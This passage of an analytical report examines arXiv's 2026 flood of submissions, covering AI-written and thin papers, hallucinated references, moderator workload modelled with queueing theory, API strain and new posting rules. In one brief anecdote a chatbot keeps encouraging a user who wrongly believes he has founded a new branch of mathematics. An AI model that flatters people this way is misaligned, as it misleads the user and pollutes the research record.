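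The growth of AI as a research subject is the strongest rival explanation, at least for the years up to 2025. It accounts for the whole acceleration after 2022, since only computer science was growing faster than before. It does not explain the growth after that, because papers listed under cs.AI were 4.9% below their earlier trend from December 2025 to September 2026. They still grew by about 40% a year, which doubles the number in two years. This is hard to reconcile with the sixfold rise in cs.AI that 闻乐 relayed from arXiv's announcement. Contaldi's counts include cross-listed papers and cover nine months of each year, which may explain part of the gap.

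An increase in the number of researchers would normally raise submissions gradually, and the world did not train enough mathematicians in twelve months to double the field's output. Journals were also receiving more manuscripts, which suggests that the growth did not come only from researchers posting work they had previously sent just to journals. The Scholarly Kitchen (2026), a blog about academic publishing, reported that submissions in the first quarter of 2026 rose by 81% at journals that had received fewer than 15 a quarter, and by 20% at those that had received more than 1,500. It added that honest causes, such as expanding fields and growing research capacity around the world, could produce the same pattern.

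Conference deadlines can raise submissions in particular months, especially in computer science. Most deadlines fall at the same time each year, so comparing one September with another removes most of their effect, as does Contaldi's adjustment for each calendar month. A new or postponed deadline could still inflate a single month's total, but it could hardly explain the growth in mathematics. Year-on-year growth there rose from 32% in May to 79% in August, and September's total was more than double that of a year earlier.

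### The share that AI can explain

Contaldi's figures allow a rough division of the 15,700 papers by which September 2026 exceeded the old trend. Mathematics grew by 4,258 papers between September 2025 and September 2026. This was 62% of the increase outside computer science, so that increase was about 6,900. arXiv received 19,649 papers without a computer science listing in September 2026, so it must have received about 12,800 a year earlier. At the usual growth of 8.1% a year, that number would have risen to about 13,800. The actual number was about 5,800 higher, which is 37% of the 15,700. The evidence links these 5,800 papers most closely to AI tools, because of when they arrived and which fields they came from.

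The same calculation for computer science, with its faster trend of 24% a year, leaves roughly 3,500 papers unexplained. AI tools are a plausible cause of these too, but the evidence is weaker because the field was already growing fast and its growth rate changed less clearly. Including them brings the share to about 60%. The remaining 40% or so comes mainly from growth that was under way before agentic models appeared, much of it in research about AI. Language models may have helped with some of those papers too, but the counts don't show how many.

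This evidence does not prove that AI caused the extra papers, because an unrelated change that affected mathematics and theoretical fields in early 2026 would produce the same pattern. Contaldi knows of no such change. Telescoper's statement that AI drives most of the growth is defensible only if one counts the less certain papers in computer science or treats research about AI as growth driven by AI.

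## What makes a submission low quality

Contaldi's counts show that arXiv announced many more papers in 2026, but they don't measure quality. In the October announcement, which Gault quotes, arXiv reported more "thin papers of narrow scope", more single studies split into several papers, and a marked increase in dense, AI-written papers. Critics call all of these slop, along with surveys that only list other people's work, papers with invented references, and theories worked out with a chatbot. A moderator can spot some of these faults in seconds but can find others only by following the whole argument.

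### Traces of unchecked AI output

The easiest fault to recognise is a chatbot's remark to the author that the author forgot to delete. Dietterich gave two examples in May 2026, reported in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). In one, the chatbot offers to change a 200-word summary. In the other, it says that the data in a table are only illustrative and tells the author to fill in the real numbers. The second is far more serious, because the paper may report an experiment that nobody carried out. Software can search for the usual phrases, and a moderator who finds one needs little further evidence.

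A hallucinated reference is harder to spot because it looks like any other. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a check of papers on computing education, describes one with a real title and the right conference, but every listed author was wrong and no paper in that volume started on the page given. To find such errors, a moderator has to look up each reference, and the average arXiv paper has about 30 of them, going by the totals in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*. Even a search can mislead, because Google Scholar has entries for a growing number of non-existent works, created because earlier papers cited them.

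Dietterich argues that if one false reference shows the authors did not check a model's output, nobody can trust anything in the paper. arXiv now suspends such authors for a year. His argument is convincing if the results may also have come from a model, but less so if a careful experimenter let a model fill in some background citations. That can still do harm, though. Tay, who heads data services at Singapore Management University's library, warns that reviews may repeat an unreliable paper's claims until they look like a field's consensus.

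A model can also cite a real paper for a claim that the paper does not make. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* describes this as the more common problem. A moderator who checks only that the reference exists will not notice the error.

### Papers with too little in them

A good survey compares conflicting results and identifies open problems, which requires an author who knows the field. A poor one describes each work in a sentence or two, perhaps accurately, but doesn't compare them. The technology site 404 Media reported arXiv's complaint that such surveys were little more than annotated bibliographies. A moderator from the same field can often recognize one from its abstract and section headings.

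Surveys are more likely than other papers to contain AI-generated text, but there are fewer of them. For computer science papers from 2025, *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* puts the AI-generated share at 28.2% among surveys, reviews and position papers and 18.9% among the rest, though the rest include almost six times as many AI-generated papers. These estimates are based on wording, so they don't show how many surveys lacked substance. The detection method also flagged 13.1% of surveys written before ChatGPT as AI-generated, compared with 1.9% of other papers, and needed a correction for this.

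A thin paper contains only a little new research. Its author may have run one more data set through a standard program, or proved a known theorem under a slightly weaker assumption. The result can be correct. The abstract usually shows how narrow the question is, but the moderator still has to decide whether anyone in the field would want the answer.

Salami slicing produces thin papers from a study that was big enough for a proper one. Suppose a team tests a battery material at three temperatures and writes a separate paper on each. The team gets credit three times, and readers have to find all three papers to learn what temperature does. A moderator who sees only one of them has no reason to object. The others may arrive months later or from a co-author's account. arXiv can ask authors to merge similar submissions, but someone has to notice the similarity first. (Some splits are reasonable,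 for instance when one large experiment answers questions for two different fields.)

Neither practice is new, but before AI each extra paper took time to write. Boboris describes an "easily discernible, practical limit" on how fast anyone could produce independent papers. Moderators could restrict the few people who were well above it.

Some authors deliberately write thin papers to pad their publication lists. Ginsparg described two forms of this to Singh: surveys without content, and groups of authors who cite one another to raise their citation counts. Paper mills, which sell authorship of ready-made papers, serve the same demand. Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Times Higher Education that in computer science a complete paper on arXiv can itself confer status. Padding is hard to see in a single manuscript because it is distinguished by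 the author's motive. It shows, if at all, in a pattern across many papers and their citations.

### Why good prose is no longer a sign of care

Dense AI-written papers, unlike thin ones, seem to contain a great deal. Ginsparg told Singh that the abstract and single paragraphs may look reasonable, but that a reader who tries to follow the logic finds whole steps missing. The introduction may make grand claims that the conclusion never mentions. A moderator who skims ten or fifteen abstracts a day will probably miss these flaws.

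Other authors are sincere but mistaken. Ginsparg mentioned a news story about a man who spent three weeks certain that he had discovered a new branch of mathematics after a chatbot kept encouraging him. Authors like this lack the training to notice that their papers are wrong or meaningless. The threat of suspension is unlikely to deter them because they believe their results.

Amateurs sent arXiv mistaken discoveries long before chatbots existed, and moderators could recognise most of them at a glance. Ginsparg calls this the "one look approximation to peer review". If an author claimed that Einstein was wrong but showed no knowledge of the evidence for relativity, moderators didn't have to check the equations. The method worked because it took years to learn how researchers in a field write and argue. A chatbot can now supply the vocabulary, the layout and a plausible list of references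 in minutes.

Good prose has become a weaker sign of careful work, as a hypothetical example illustrates. Suppose that 80 of every 100 submissions are careful, and that 90% of the careful papers and 30% of the careless ones are well written. Then 72 careful and 6 careless papers are well written, so a moderator who assumes that a well-written paper is careful is right 92% of the time. Of the 22 badly written papers, 14 are careless, so these deserve a closer look. Now suppose that a language model makes 95% of both groups read well. The well-written papers then include 76 careful and 19 careless ones, so 80% are careful, the same share as among all submissions.

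Good prose can even become a bad sign, if careless authors leave all the writing to a model while careful ones still do some of it themselves. Kusumegi and colleagues found evidence of this. They scored the complexity of each paper's writing by sentence length and syllables per word, then checked which preprints posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. More complex writing went with a better chance of publication among papers without signs of AI use, but with a worse chance among AI-assisted papers.

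The same reversal appeared on arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, and also when the measure was promotional language. It appeared again in 7,243 submissions to a leading machine learning conference, where reviewers' scores were available for both accepted and rejected papers. These results compare simpler papers with more complex ones within each group, so they do not mean that AI-assisted papers were worse on average.

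Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex AI-written language often disguises weak research. Their finding may have other explanations. Text straight from a model may be more complex than text the author has revised, so high complexity may be a sign that the author did little work after the model had finished. Reviewers may also have recognised the style and marked papers down for it. The data come from early models, and a moderator who rejected papers for long words today would turn away many honest authors.

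Ginsparg has been building software that looks for less obvious signs, such as how much information the text carries for its length, how it uses very common words, and whether it is structured like a set of slides. The software picks out papers for a person to read closely. Such tools do not stay useful for long. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier that AI models keep changing and that users react to arXiv's measures.

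### How common hallucinated references are

Hallucinated references are the only one of these faults that researchers have counted on a large scale, because a cited work either exists or does not. For *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Ginsparg and colleagues looked up the titles of 111 million references in scholarly databases. A few genuine references always fail such a search, for example because software misread the title. The researchers therefore took the failure rate from before ChatGPT as normal and counted only the excess:

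hallucinated share = share not found now − share not found before ChatGPT.

| Collection | Papers examined | Hallucinated share of references, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 1,465,145 | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (biology) | 261,928 | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (social science and law) | 421,698 | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (published biomedical papers) | 374,807 | 0.27% | 8,140 |

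These are probably underestimates, because the method misses references that give a real title with fake authors, like the one in *Testing Our Foundations*.

False references on arXiv are spread thinly over many papers. Between January 2020 and August 2025, the share of papers with a few untraceable references (up to a tenth of the list) rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half untraceable rose by only 0.1 points. Most of these papers therefore look like ordinary research with one or two bad citations rather than wholesale fabrications.

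Moderators catch some hallucinated references. The hallucination rate in 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv had rejected was 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones, although moderators don't systematically check references. An estimated 78.8% of the hallucinated references still got through, largely because arXiv accepts far more papers than it rejects.

The best-known figures on fabricated references come from biomedicine. For *Fabricated citations*, a letter in *The Lancet* of May 2026, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues checked about 2.5 million papers in PubMed Central, dated from January 2023 to 18 February 2026 according to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations*. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Among 97.1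 million references, they found 4,046 fabricated ones in 2,810 papers. When three reviewers examined 500 entries, 91% of the references the system had flagged as fabricated really were. This check did not measure how many fabricated references the system had missed.

The letter by Topaz and colleagues may have missed many fabricated references. Its rate for early 2026 is 51.3 per 10,000 papers, or 0.013% of all references at about 39 references per paper. Zhao and colleagues estimated 0.27% for the same database in August 2025, about 20 times as much. Topaz and colleagues counted only references they had classified as fabricated, while Zhao and colleagues estimated an excess of untraceable references without deciding which references belonged to it. That excess could include other kinds of untraceable reference that became more common after 2022. Both studies found a steep rise, but the estimated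 rate depends heavily on the method.

The biomedical rate therefore can't be used to estimate the rate on arXiv, which also covers different fields and posts papers before peer review. At one in 277, about 146 of September's 40,363 papers would be affected. Zhao and colleagues measured an increase of 3.6 percentage points on arXiv, which would mean about 1,460 papers if it had not changed since August 2025.

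Peer review does not reliably remove false references either. Zhao and colleagues traced false references from bioRxiv preprints to the published articles and found that 85.3% remained. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) reports nearly 300 papers with at least one false reference at three leading conferences on language technology in 2024 and 2025. Half of these papers came from the most recent conference.

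### Correct theorems in bulk

A paper can be free of all these errors and still be hard to justify posting. For example, someone could ask a model how many ways there are to cover a strip four squares wide and *n* squares long with dominoes and one other shape. The model finds a formula and writes a formal proof, which is accepted by a proof assistant, a program that checks every logical step. Changing the shape or the width of the strip gives another theorem, and a standard method works in every case, so this person could have 50 new, correct theorems within a week and a paper for each.

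The proof assistant confirms that each proof establishes its formal statement. It does not check whether the abstract describes that statement fairly, whether someone has already published the result, or whether the result interests anyone. arXiv's test of originality and significance still applies, but a moderator has to make that subjective judgment 50 times, with no mistake to cite as a reason for rejection.

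In *No. 028*, Torres (2026) summarises a warning by the mathematician Eric Dolores-Cuenca that paper mills could train AI systems to find important problems, solve them and sell the solutions to researchers, who would submit them under their own names. The mathematics would be correct and even useful, but the researchers would commit fraud by taking credit for it. Software that detects AI text would not help, because the buyer can reword the paper. Dolores-Cuenca describes a future threat rather than a known case.

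There is a reasonable case for posting every correct paper. Storing a paper costs little, and nobody can be sure which results will matter; a physicist may need one of those tiling formulas in ten years. A program can check correctness without favouring famous authors, whereas judgments of significance depend on the moderator. Avasthi similarly argues that the amount of science entering the record should depend on how much science people do, not on how many hours volunteers can spare. Avasthi considers AI-assisted research human science because people still choose the questions and judge the results. The 50 tiling papers hardly meet that condition, since their author chose one question and let a program vary it.

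The case against low-quality submissions starts with the time they take from readers. If 500 people follow a category and each spends 30 seconds on a new abstract, one paper takes more than four hours of their combined time, longer than Contaldi's model took to produce a complete first draft. Fifty such papers would take more than 200 hours, and readers who start to skim may miss an important result. Kusumegi and colleagues also warn that a large volume of superficially convincing work could obscure important ideas. Cutts (2026), in *Publishing a paper a week is a bad thing, actually*, objects to high output in general and asks whether "excel or exit" would serve science better than "publish or perish".

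Much of the disagreement arises because arXiv both stores papers permanently and announces them to everyone who follows a category. Correctness is a sensible test for storage, where an unwanted theorem does little harm, but not for the daily mailing, where every addition takes up readers' time. A searchable database could hold all 50 theorems without sending out 50 titles, but arXiv doesn't offer storage without announcement, so an author who submits there is asking for both.

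### How many of September's papers fell short

arXiv wrote in October that "many" of the submissions it was receiving did not meet its requirements. It gave no number, and Dietterich, who blamed a small group of authors, gave no figures either.

The answer also depends on which requirement one applies. The sentence about "many" submissions follows a list of requirements: authors must disclose their use of AI, and the research must be of scholarly interest and advance the field. If authors had to disclose any AI use, even language editing, more than half of recent astronomy papers might fail, by Saad and Ting's estimates. The share that fail because the research is worthless could be far smaller.

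Counts of hallucinated references are an unreliable measure of how many submissions are low quality. At the rates of August 2025, about 1,460 of September's papers would contain a few, and in about 40 at least half the references would be untraceable. Many of the 1,460 may be sound research with a careless bibliography, and a survey or argument with no substance can have perfect references. Rejections are no better as a measure, because moderators miss some bad papers and sometimes refuse good ones.

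To get a real estimate, experts would have to grade a random sample of the month's submissions, including those that arXiv refused. With a sample of 400 papers, the statistical error would be at most about five percentage points, though the experts would also disagree about what counts as significant. arXiv has not announced a study like this for September 2026.

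## What it means for arXiv to be overwhelmed

News reports in October 2026 called arXiv overwhelmed or even collapsing, which could mean that moderators had more papers than they could check promptly, that the servers had more traffic than they could handle, or that the service had stopped working. There is strong evidence that moderators had too much work. The servers did struggle at times in May and June, but probably not because of new papers. The service never stopped, so "collapsing" was inaccurate that autumn. It makes more sense as a warning, because a backlog can quickly become unmanageable once papers arrive faster than people can check them.

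### arXiv kept announcing papers

Authors could still submit papers, and Times Higher Education reported that arXiv received a record 42,152 in October. arXiv also kept making papers public, including all the mathematics papers that Contaldi counted for September. It announced no new papers on 7 September and changed its schedule around 12 October, but both days were American public holidays and it gave notice beforehand.

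The length of the queue also shows that arXiv kept announcing papers. 澎湃新闻 (2026), a Chinese news site relaying an article in *Nature*, reported that nearly 4,000 papers were waiting to become public in October. arXiv received about 1,360 papers a day that month, counting weekends. If it had stopped announcing them on 1 October, about 27,000 would have been waiting by the 20th.

By Little's law, a rule from queueing theory, the average wait in a steady queue equals the number of items waiting divided by the number that arrive each day. With 4,000 papers waiting and 1,360 arriving each day, the average is about three days, including the ordinary wait for the next announcement. Individual waits could differ widely, since the average would also be three days if nine papers in ten waited one day and the tenth waited three weeks.

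The delays seem to have been uneven. Up to early July 2026, the typical delay had not risen for any sustained period, and most papers still became public within one or two working days. Long waits were more common in a few categories, such as General Mathematics and Computers and Society, perhaps because moderators often have to decide whether a paper belongs there. But announcement dates don't cover papers that moderators rejected or were still holding, and the jump to 40,000 submissions came later. In the October statement that Gault quoted, Dietterich said that good papers could be delayed for days or weeks, but he didn't say how many papers were affected.

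### More work for each moderator

arXiv has recruited moderators, but submissions have grown faster. The table compares September 2026 with October 2023, an earlier record month. The earlier figures come from *Annual Report 2023*. For 2026, the numbers of submissions and tickets come from Boboris and the number of moderators from 澎湃新闻.

| | October 2023 | September 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
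| New submissions | 20,710 | 40,363 | +95% |
| Moderators | 205 | nearly 300 | about +46% |
| Submissions per moderator | 101 | about 135 | about +33% |
| Support tickets | over 3,000 | almost 9,000 | about three times as many |
| Tickets per 100 submissions | about 14.5 | about 22 | about +54% |

Recruitment of moderators may have kept pace with submissions until the summer. From March to July 2026 arXiv received about 30,000 papers a month. If it already had nearly 300 moderators by then, each had about 100 papers a month, almost the same as in October 2023. The additional 10,000 papers in September raised that load by a third.

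澎湃新闻 also reported that the moderators were handling about 1,000 papers a day. This matches the 30,000 a month of spring and early summer, so it may be their usual volume rather than their limit. If 1,000 a day were their limit, and every paper needed their attention, October's submissions would have added more than 7,000 papers to the queue in 20 days.

Support tickets, the requests and problems that someone at arXiv has to deal with, have grown faster than submissions. arXiv had 30,000 in all of 2023, and at September's pace it would reach that number in less than three and a half months. If each paper had still produced as many tickets as in 2023, September would have brought about 5,800, roughly 3,000 fewer than the actual number. Appeals and disputes between authors add to this work, and the stricter endorsement rule of January 2026 probably led to more questions from newcomers. Part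 of the rise may also come from a change in what arXiv counts, since the 2023 figure is for user support, while Boboris's covers tickets for both staff and moderators.

In 2023 five staff members, the scientific director and several part-time students did arXiv's editorial and support work. arXiv has hired more people since, but it had only about 27 employees shortly before it left Cornell, and in September it received more than 400 tickets per working day.

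Sigurðsson told CERN Courier in July that rejections had risen and that holds had risen faster. Many held papers are eventually rejected, but a faster rise in holds can also mean that more acceptable papers are delayed. Suppose that moderators used to hold 50 of every 1,000 submissions and reject 30 of those, and that they now hold 150 and reject 60. Rejections would have doubled and holds tripled, while the number of papers held and then released would have risen from 20 to 90.

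Sigurðsson gave no rates, but a rough rejection rate follows from two of Zhao, Ginsparg and colleagues' figures: the 4.5 times higher hallucination rate in rejected manuscripts and the 78.8% of hallucinated references that got through. If both groups of papers had equally long reference lists, the share of submissions rejected, *r*, satisfies

(1 − r) / (1 − r + 4.5r) = 0.788,

which makes *r* about 5.6%, or one submission in 18. Their estimates run only to August 2025, and the rate was probably higher a year later.

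A moderator's workload depends more on the number of holds than on the number of rejections. Suppose one paper in five needs a closer look, each look takes 20 minutes, and moderators share the work equally. In October 2023, 205 moderators would have had about 4,140 papers to look at, or 20 each, which takes just under seven hours a month. In September 2026, 300 moderators would have had about 8,070, or 27 each, which takes nine hours. Moderators are unpaid and do this work in addition to their jobs.

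The true workload is probably higher. If holds have risen faster than rejections, and rejections faster than submissions, then the share of papers that need a closer look has also grown. If that share were 30% instead of 20%, each moderator would have 40 such papers and more than 13 hours of work. The estimate also leaves out appeals and the quick look at each of the remaining papers. The monthly total probably omits rejected papers, which take the most work.

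Moderators can't share the work equally either, because a specialist in robotics cannot step in for one in number theory. arXiv had 153 categories in 2023, so 300 moderators would be about two per category. Submissions in differential geometry nearly tripled in the year to September 2026, so its moderators must have faced a far larger increase than the average across arXiv. Even in 2023, arXiv reported that many categories needed more moderators, and that holds were more frequent and longer when each moderator had many papers to handle.

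### Why a backlog can grow without limit

Take one moderator who can check an average of two held papers per working day. In the simplest model from queueing theory, papers arrive at random and some take longer to check than others. The average time a paper spends on hold, in working days, is then

1 / (papers checked per day − papers arriving per day).

The average hold lasts 2.5 days if 1.6 papers arrive per day, 5 days if 1.8 arrive, and 10 days if 1.9 arrive. So an increase of less than a fifth in papers makes the wait four times as long, even though the moderator can still keep up on average. This happens because the moderator can't save spare time from quiet days for the papers that pile up on later busy days. One would therefore expect waits of "days or weeks" in a category where the moderator has almost no time to spare, even without a breakdown.

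Once arrivals exceed capacity, the queue keeps growing. If 2.4 papers arrive per day and the moderator checks two, the backlog grows by 0.4 papers a day. After a year of 250 working days, 100 papers are waiting, and a new one has to wait 50 working days. A year later, the wait is 100 working days. A single quiet month would not clear the backlog, because the moderator can catch up only while fewer than two papers arrive per day.

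For most of arXiv's history, research was slow enough to keep submissions well below this point. An author who needed six months per paper sent two a year, and a moderator could deal with each in a few minutes. An author who lets a model write a paper in an afternoon could finish 20 in a month. If the text is so fluent that the moderator has to read each paper for half an hour to find the missing steps, those 20 papers take ten hours to moderate. Because submission is free, none of the burden of that extra work falls on the author.

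This is also how a few authors can take up so much of the moderators' time, as Dietterich complained in his statement to Gault. Suppose that 300 people each send five poor papers in September and everyone else sends one paper. The 300 are less than 1% of submitters, and their 1,500 papers are less than 4% of the total. But if a poor paper takes 20 minutes to assess and an ordinary one takes two, those 1,500 papers take up 28% of the moderators' time.

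Real backlogs eventually stop growing, because some authors post their papers elsewhere and some moderators work longer hours. Moderators can also check each paper less carefully, which shortens the queue but lets more bad papers through, so a short queue does not prove that moderation is working. arXiv could announce every paper on time and still lose its value to readers if they no longer trusted the papers. Ginsparg may have had this kind of failure in mind when he told Data & Society in 2025 that language models were "an existential threat to the entire enterprise".

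arXiv can also add capacity, but not quickly. Between the end of 2023 and October 2026 the number of moderators grew by about 15% a year, while submissions grew by 40% a year from September 2024 to September 2026. If both rates continued for another two years, each moderator would have about 200 submissions a month in September 2028, compared with 135 in September 2026. Software might help, and arXiv is testing moderation tools based on language models, but Dietterich said in the *Nature* article relayed by 澎湃新闻 that they were still far from deployment. Sigurðsson explained the monthly limit, which reduces arrivals instead, as a way to keep the volunteers from being crushed by the volume.

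People who say arXiv is collapsing may mean that it is heading for this kind of unlimited backlog. Testing that would require the number of papers on hold at the end of each month. A single count of nearly 4,000 can't show whether the queue was growing, and a backlog of about three days' submissions was still far from unmanageable.

### Strain on the servers

arXiv's technical trouble came months before the record totals and affected a different part of the service. It concerned the API, an interface that lets computer programs, rather than people with a browser, search arXiv and collect information about papers. On 1 May 2026 Montgomery (2026), writing from the Perimeter Institute, a Canadian centre for theoretical physics, asked arXiv to allow it more requests. The institute used software to collect papers from arXiv automatically, and the software had suspended the connection because arXiv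 kept refusing its requests.

Two weeks later Maltzan (2026), a member of arXiv's staff, explained in *Quick Update on API Usage and Rate Limits* that such requests would have to wait because API use was very high and the load on the servers was growing. arXiv would not raise anyone's allowance until it had made the servers more stable and reduced the number of 503 errors, which a server sends when it temporarily cannot handle a request. Maltzan also announced plans to replace the API platform at some point with one that could handle more traffic.

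On 3 June, Maltzan (2026) reported in *Rate limit issue* that for several days the arXiv API had responded slowly, returned more 503 errors and refused users for sending requests too quickly. arXiv had traced the problem to new traffic, which it had limited, and Maltzan expected the API to perform normally again. Within two days, a user replied that the refusals were back.

New submissions could hardly have caused this. At about 30,000 a month, one arrived every minute and a half. A single program that keeps to arXiv's limit of one request every three seconds can send 30 requests in that time. Processing a submission takes more computing than answering a search, since arXiv has to build a PDF, but submissions are still a small part of what the servers do. They were already serving more than 5 million active users a month in 2023.

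Maltzan did not identify the source of the traffic. One member of the mailing list, David Farmer, presumed that AI companies were responsible and suggested that arXiv charge them. Another argued that everyone was now using AI agents and that arXiv should offer a connection designed for them. Both explanations are plausible, and in either case AI would have increased the number of machines reading arXiv as well as the number of papers on it. But neither man presented traffic data. Maltzan also wrote only about the API and did not mention any failure of the website or the submission system.

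arXiv is moving its systems to the cloud, which means renting computing capacity from a large provider instead of relying on local machines. It would be easy to take this for an emergency response to the surge, but the plan is much older. According to arXiv's *2020 roadmap*, its local service provider had several major outages in 2019 that directly affected arXiv, which then decided to move some of its older services. In 2023 it began the larger job of moving the rest and updating its code, with new developers and a gift for the purpose from the Simons Foundation. arXiv scheduled the move of its database for 28 October 2026, near the end of the busiest month it had ever had.

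## Rules on what may be posted and by whom

arXiv tried four narrower rules in a little over six months before it limited everyone to two papers a month. One screens papers by type, another requires newcomers to have someone in the field vouch for them, a third requires an English text, and the fourth suspends authors who submit AI output without checking it. Each rule saves moderators some work, but it misses most kinds of low-quality paper and can burden careful researchers.

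### Surveys and position papers

On 31 October 2025 arXiv's computer science section stopped considering surveys and position papers (papers that argue for an opinion) until a journal or conference has accepted them after peer review, as arXiv explained in *Attention Authors* (2025). Authors have to send proof of acceptance with the paper, and without it arXiv will probably reject the submission. Ordinary research papers need no such proof. (404 Media at first gave the impression that they did, and had to correct its story.)

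arXiv called this enforcement of old rules because it had never accepted such papers as a matter of course. Moderators had let in a few when the topic was of academic interest and they knew the author. By autumn 2025 hundreds of surveys were arriving every month, and for each one a moderator had to decide whether it deserved an exception. Under the new practice, journal and conference referees make that decision. For authors, though, it was a new rule in all but name, since someone who could post an unpublished survey in September could no longer do so in November.

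arXiv gave no figures to show that AI-written surveys were a large part of its problem. In *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, Yanai Elazar and Maria Antoniak estimated that about 12,000 of the computer science papers posted in 2025 were surveys or position papers and about 141,000 were not. From samples of abstracts, they estimated that the detector Pangram would flag 4,783 papers in the first group as AI-generated and 26,801 in the second. If arXiv had excluded the whole first group, it would have removed about 15% of the flagged papers, and more than half of the papers it turned away would have had no flag. Even the flagged papers were not all machine-written throughout. When Elazar and Antoniak ran the detector on the full text of papers with a flagged abstract, it flagged only 57.9% of them.

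They conclude that the rule makes little sense as a way to save moderators' time, and that, judging by raw counts, arXiv would do better to ban research papers. That goes too far, because arXiv exists to distribute research papers. Surveys may also take up more of moderators' time than their share of submissions suggests, because a survey has no new result for a moderator to look for. They could count only the papers that arXiv had posted, and nobody outside arXiv knows how many surveys moderators were already reading and rejecting.

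Their figures are more damaging on the question of who bears the cost.

| Computer science category | Surveys and position papers | Papers flagged as AI-generated |
|---|---|---|
| Computers and Society | 49.2% | 20.2% |
| Software Engineering | 23.4% | 10.6% |
| Artificial Intelligence | 15.8% | 13.0% |
| Cryptography and Security | 15.2% | 13.8% |
| Machine Learning | 5.7% | 9.9% |
| Computer Vision | 2.4% | 7.0% |

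The rule could affect nearly half the papers in Computers and Society but hardly any in Computer Vision. Researchers who study the social effects of technology often combine a literature review, an argument and some data in one paper, and a moderator has to decide which of these it mainly is. Authors can still post a survey once a journal accepts it, but that takes months, and preprints exist to avoid that wait. Some authors can use a university repository instead. The Stanford Digital Repository, for example, invited Stanford's computer scientists to post their surveys and position papers there. Researchers without a university affiliation don't have this option.

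The rule covers the annotated bibliographies that a chatbot can produce on demand, but not AI-written papers that report experiments, including experiments that never took place. It may also be easy to evade. A contact at arXiv told Elazar and Antoniak that software makes the first selection from the title and abstract alone and passes suspected surveys to a moderator. An author might get a survey past the software by adding a small experiment and mentioning it in the abstract.

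### Endorsement for newcomers

On 21 January 2026 arXiv stopped accepting an institutional email address in place of an endorsement for a first submission. People who had already posted in the same section of arXiv were exempt. According to Library Learning Space, Ralph Wijers, then chair of the Editorial Advisory Council, described the change as a response to a rising number of fraudulent submissions.

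An institutional email address shows that its owner belongs to a university, which may have tens of thousands of students, but not that the owner knows any number theory. An endorser can judge that at least roughly. Endorsers must have written a certain number of papers in the field, and arXiv counts only papers submitted between three months and five years ago, so a paper mill can't quickly create its own endorsers. arXiv can also withdraw the right to endorse from anyone who misuses it.

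The endorsement rule works best against outsiders with a university address and a theory they developed with a chatbot, but it does nothing about established authors. Sigurðsson said in CERN Courier's *At the bend in the curve* (2026) that new authors get a closer look, while a new paper from an author with a clean record usually passes unless something raises a concern. "We rely on trust," he said. That trust made sense when a researcher with a reputation to protect could write only a few papers a year. If the same researcher now posts several thin papers a month, neither the endorsement rule nor the closer look applies. A newcomer can also avoid the endorsement requirement by writing with an established author who submits the paper.

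The January change directly affected newcomers at universities. Most independent researchers already needed an endorser because they had no institutional address. A doctoral student whose adviser posts on arXiv will hardly notice the change, but one in a department where nobody does has to ask strangers for endorsement. The change affects independent researchers indirectly, because more people now approach the same endorsers. At least one astronomer already declines every request for lack of time to sort through them. Under *Math Endorsement*, a mathematician without an institutional address cannot get automatic endorsement even after claiming a co-authored paper.

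One independent researcher complained to arXiv in the month of the change and later published the exchange as *Open Letter* (2026). The researcher argued that the endorsement requirement structurally disadvantages some groups of first-time submitters, and proposed that arXiv hold their papers provisionally while its own staff review them. After the researcher disclosed a disability and asked for an accommodation, arXiv replied that "we cannot make exceptions". The letter gives only the researcher's account. The proposal would help people who know nobody in their field, but it would move work from thousands of potential endorsers to an already overworked staff of about 27.

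### An English version of every paper

The language rule had less to do with AI than the other three. Until February 2026, authors had to supply an abstract in English but could write the paper in any language. Since 11 February they have had to write it in English or add a full English translation. According to Physics Today (2026), arXiv's editors had discussed the change for several years. Wijers's reasons included the difficulty of moderating papers in unfamiliar languages and the wider readership of English papers.

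AI influenced the decision indirectly in two ways. AI-written papers had contributed to the growth in submissions, which left moderators less time for difficult cases, and free translation software had become good enough to make the requirement seem reasonable. Wijers recalled that he used to spend about 30 seconds on each paper in high-energy astrophysics and could spare no more than half an hour a day. That was enough time for 60 papers, but a single paper in a language he doesn't read could take up much of it.

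The language rule saves moderators little time across arXiv as a whole. Papers in languages other than English made up about 1% of submissions, or roughly 240 a month at the time. If each took a moderator ten extra minutes, the total was 40 hours a month, or about eight minutes for each of 300 moderators. Much of the opposition to the rule came from French mathematicians, who presumably wrote many of these papers, so the work probably fell more heavily on mathematics moderators.

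Within several weeks of the announcement in November 2025, arXiv's blog had received more than 45 comments against the rule, a number its administrators called a record. Critics wrote that the rule treats speakers of other languages as second-class participants and adds another barrier for mathematicians. Some said they might stop using arXiv, and others offered to moderate papers in their own languages. Some work in other languages is widely cited, such as a 2005 paper in French on algebraic geometry, which other researchers have cited more than 1,200 times.

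Several critics suggested that moderators could translate papers themselves when they needed to. Licia Verde, who chairs arXiv's Science Advisory Council, answered that authors should keep control over how their work appears. Sigurðsson said that arXiv wanted more papers in other languages and could accept more once moderators could read a translation. I think the offers from volunteers deserved more weight than they got, but a volunteer who reads French would also have to know the right branch of mathematics. Wijers did not expect the rule to be permanent and said arXiv would revisit it in a couple of years.

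As a filter for low-quality AI papers, the rule does almost nothing, because language models write fluent English. It may even add machine-written text to arXiv. Authors may use automatic translation if the result is faithful to the original, as Slator reported. Wijers called AI translation "good but not good enough" and told authors to check it, according to Slashdot. A mathematician who reads English poorly may find that hard, and one wrongly translated technical term can change what a theorem claims. (SSRN, the server for social science and law, stopped taking papers in other languages altogether in December 2025, and *Does SSRN accept non-English submissions?* does give research integrity as a reason.)

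### Suspension for unchecked AI output

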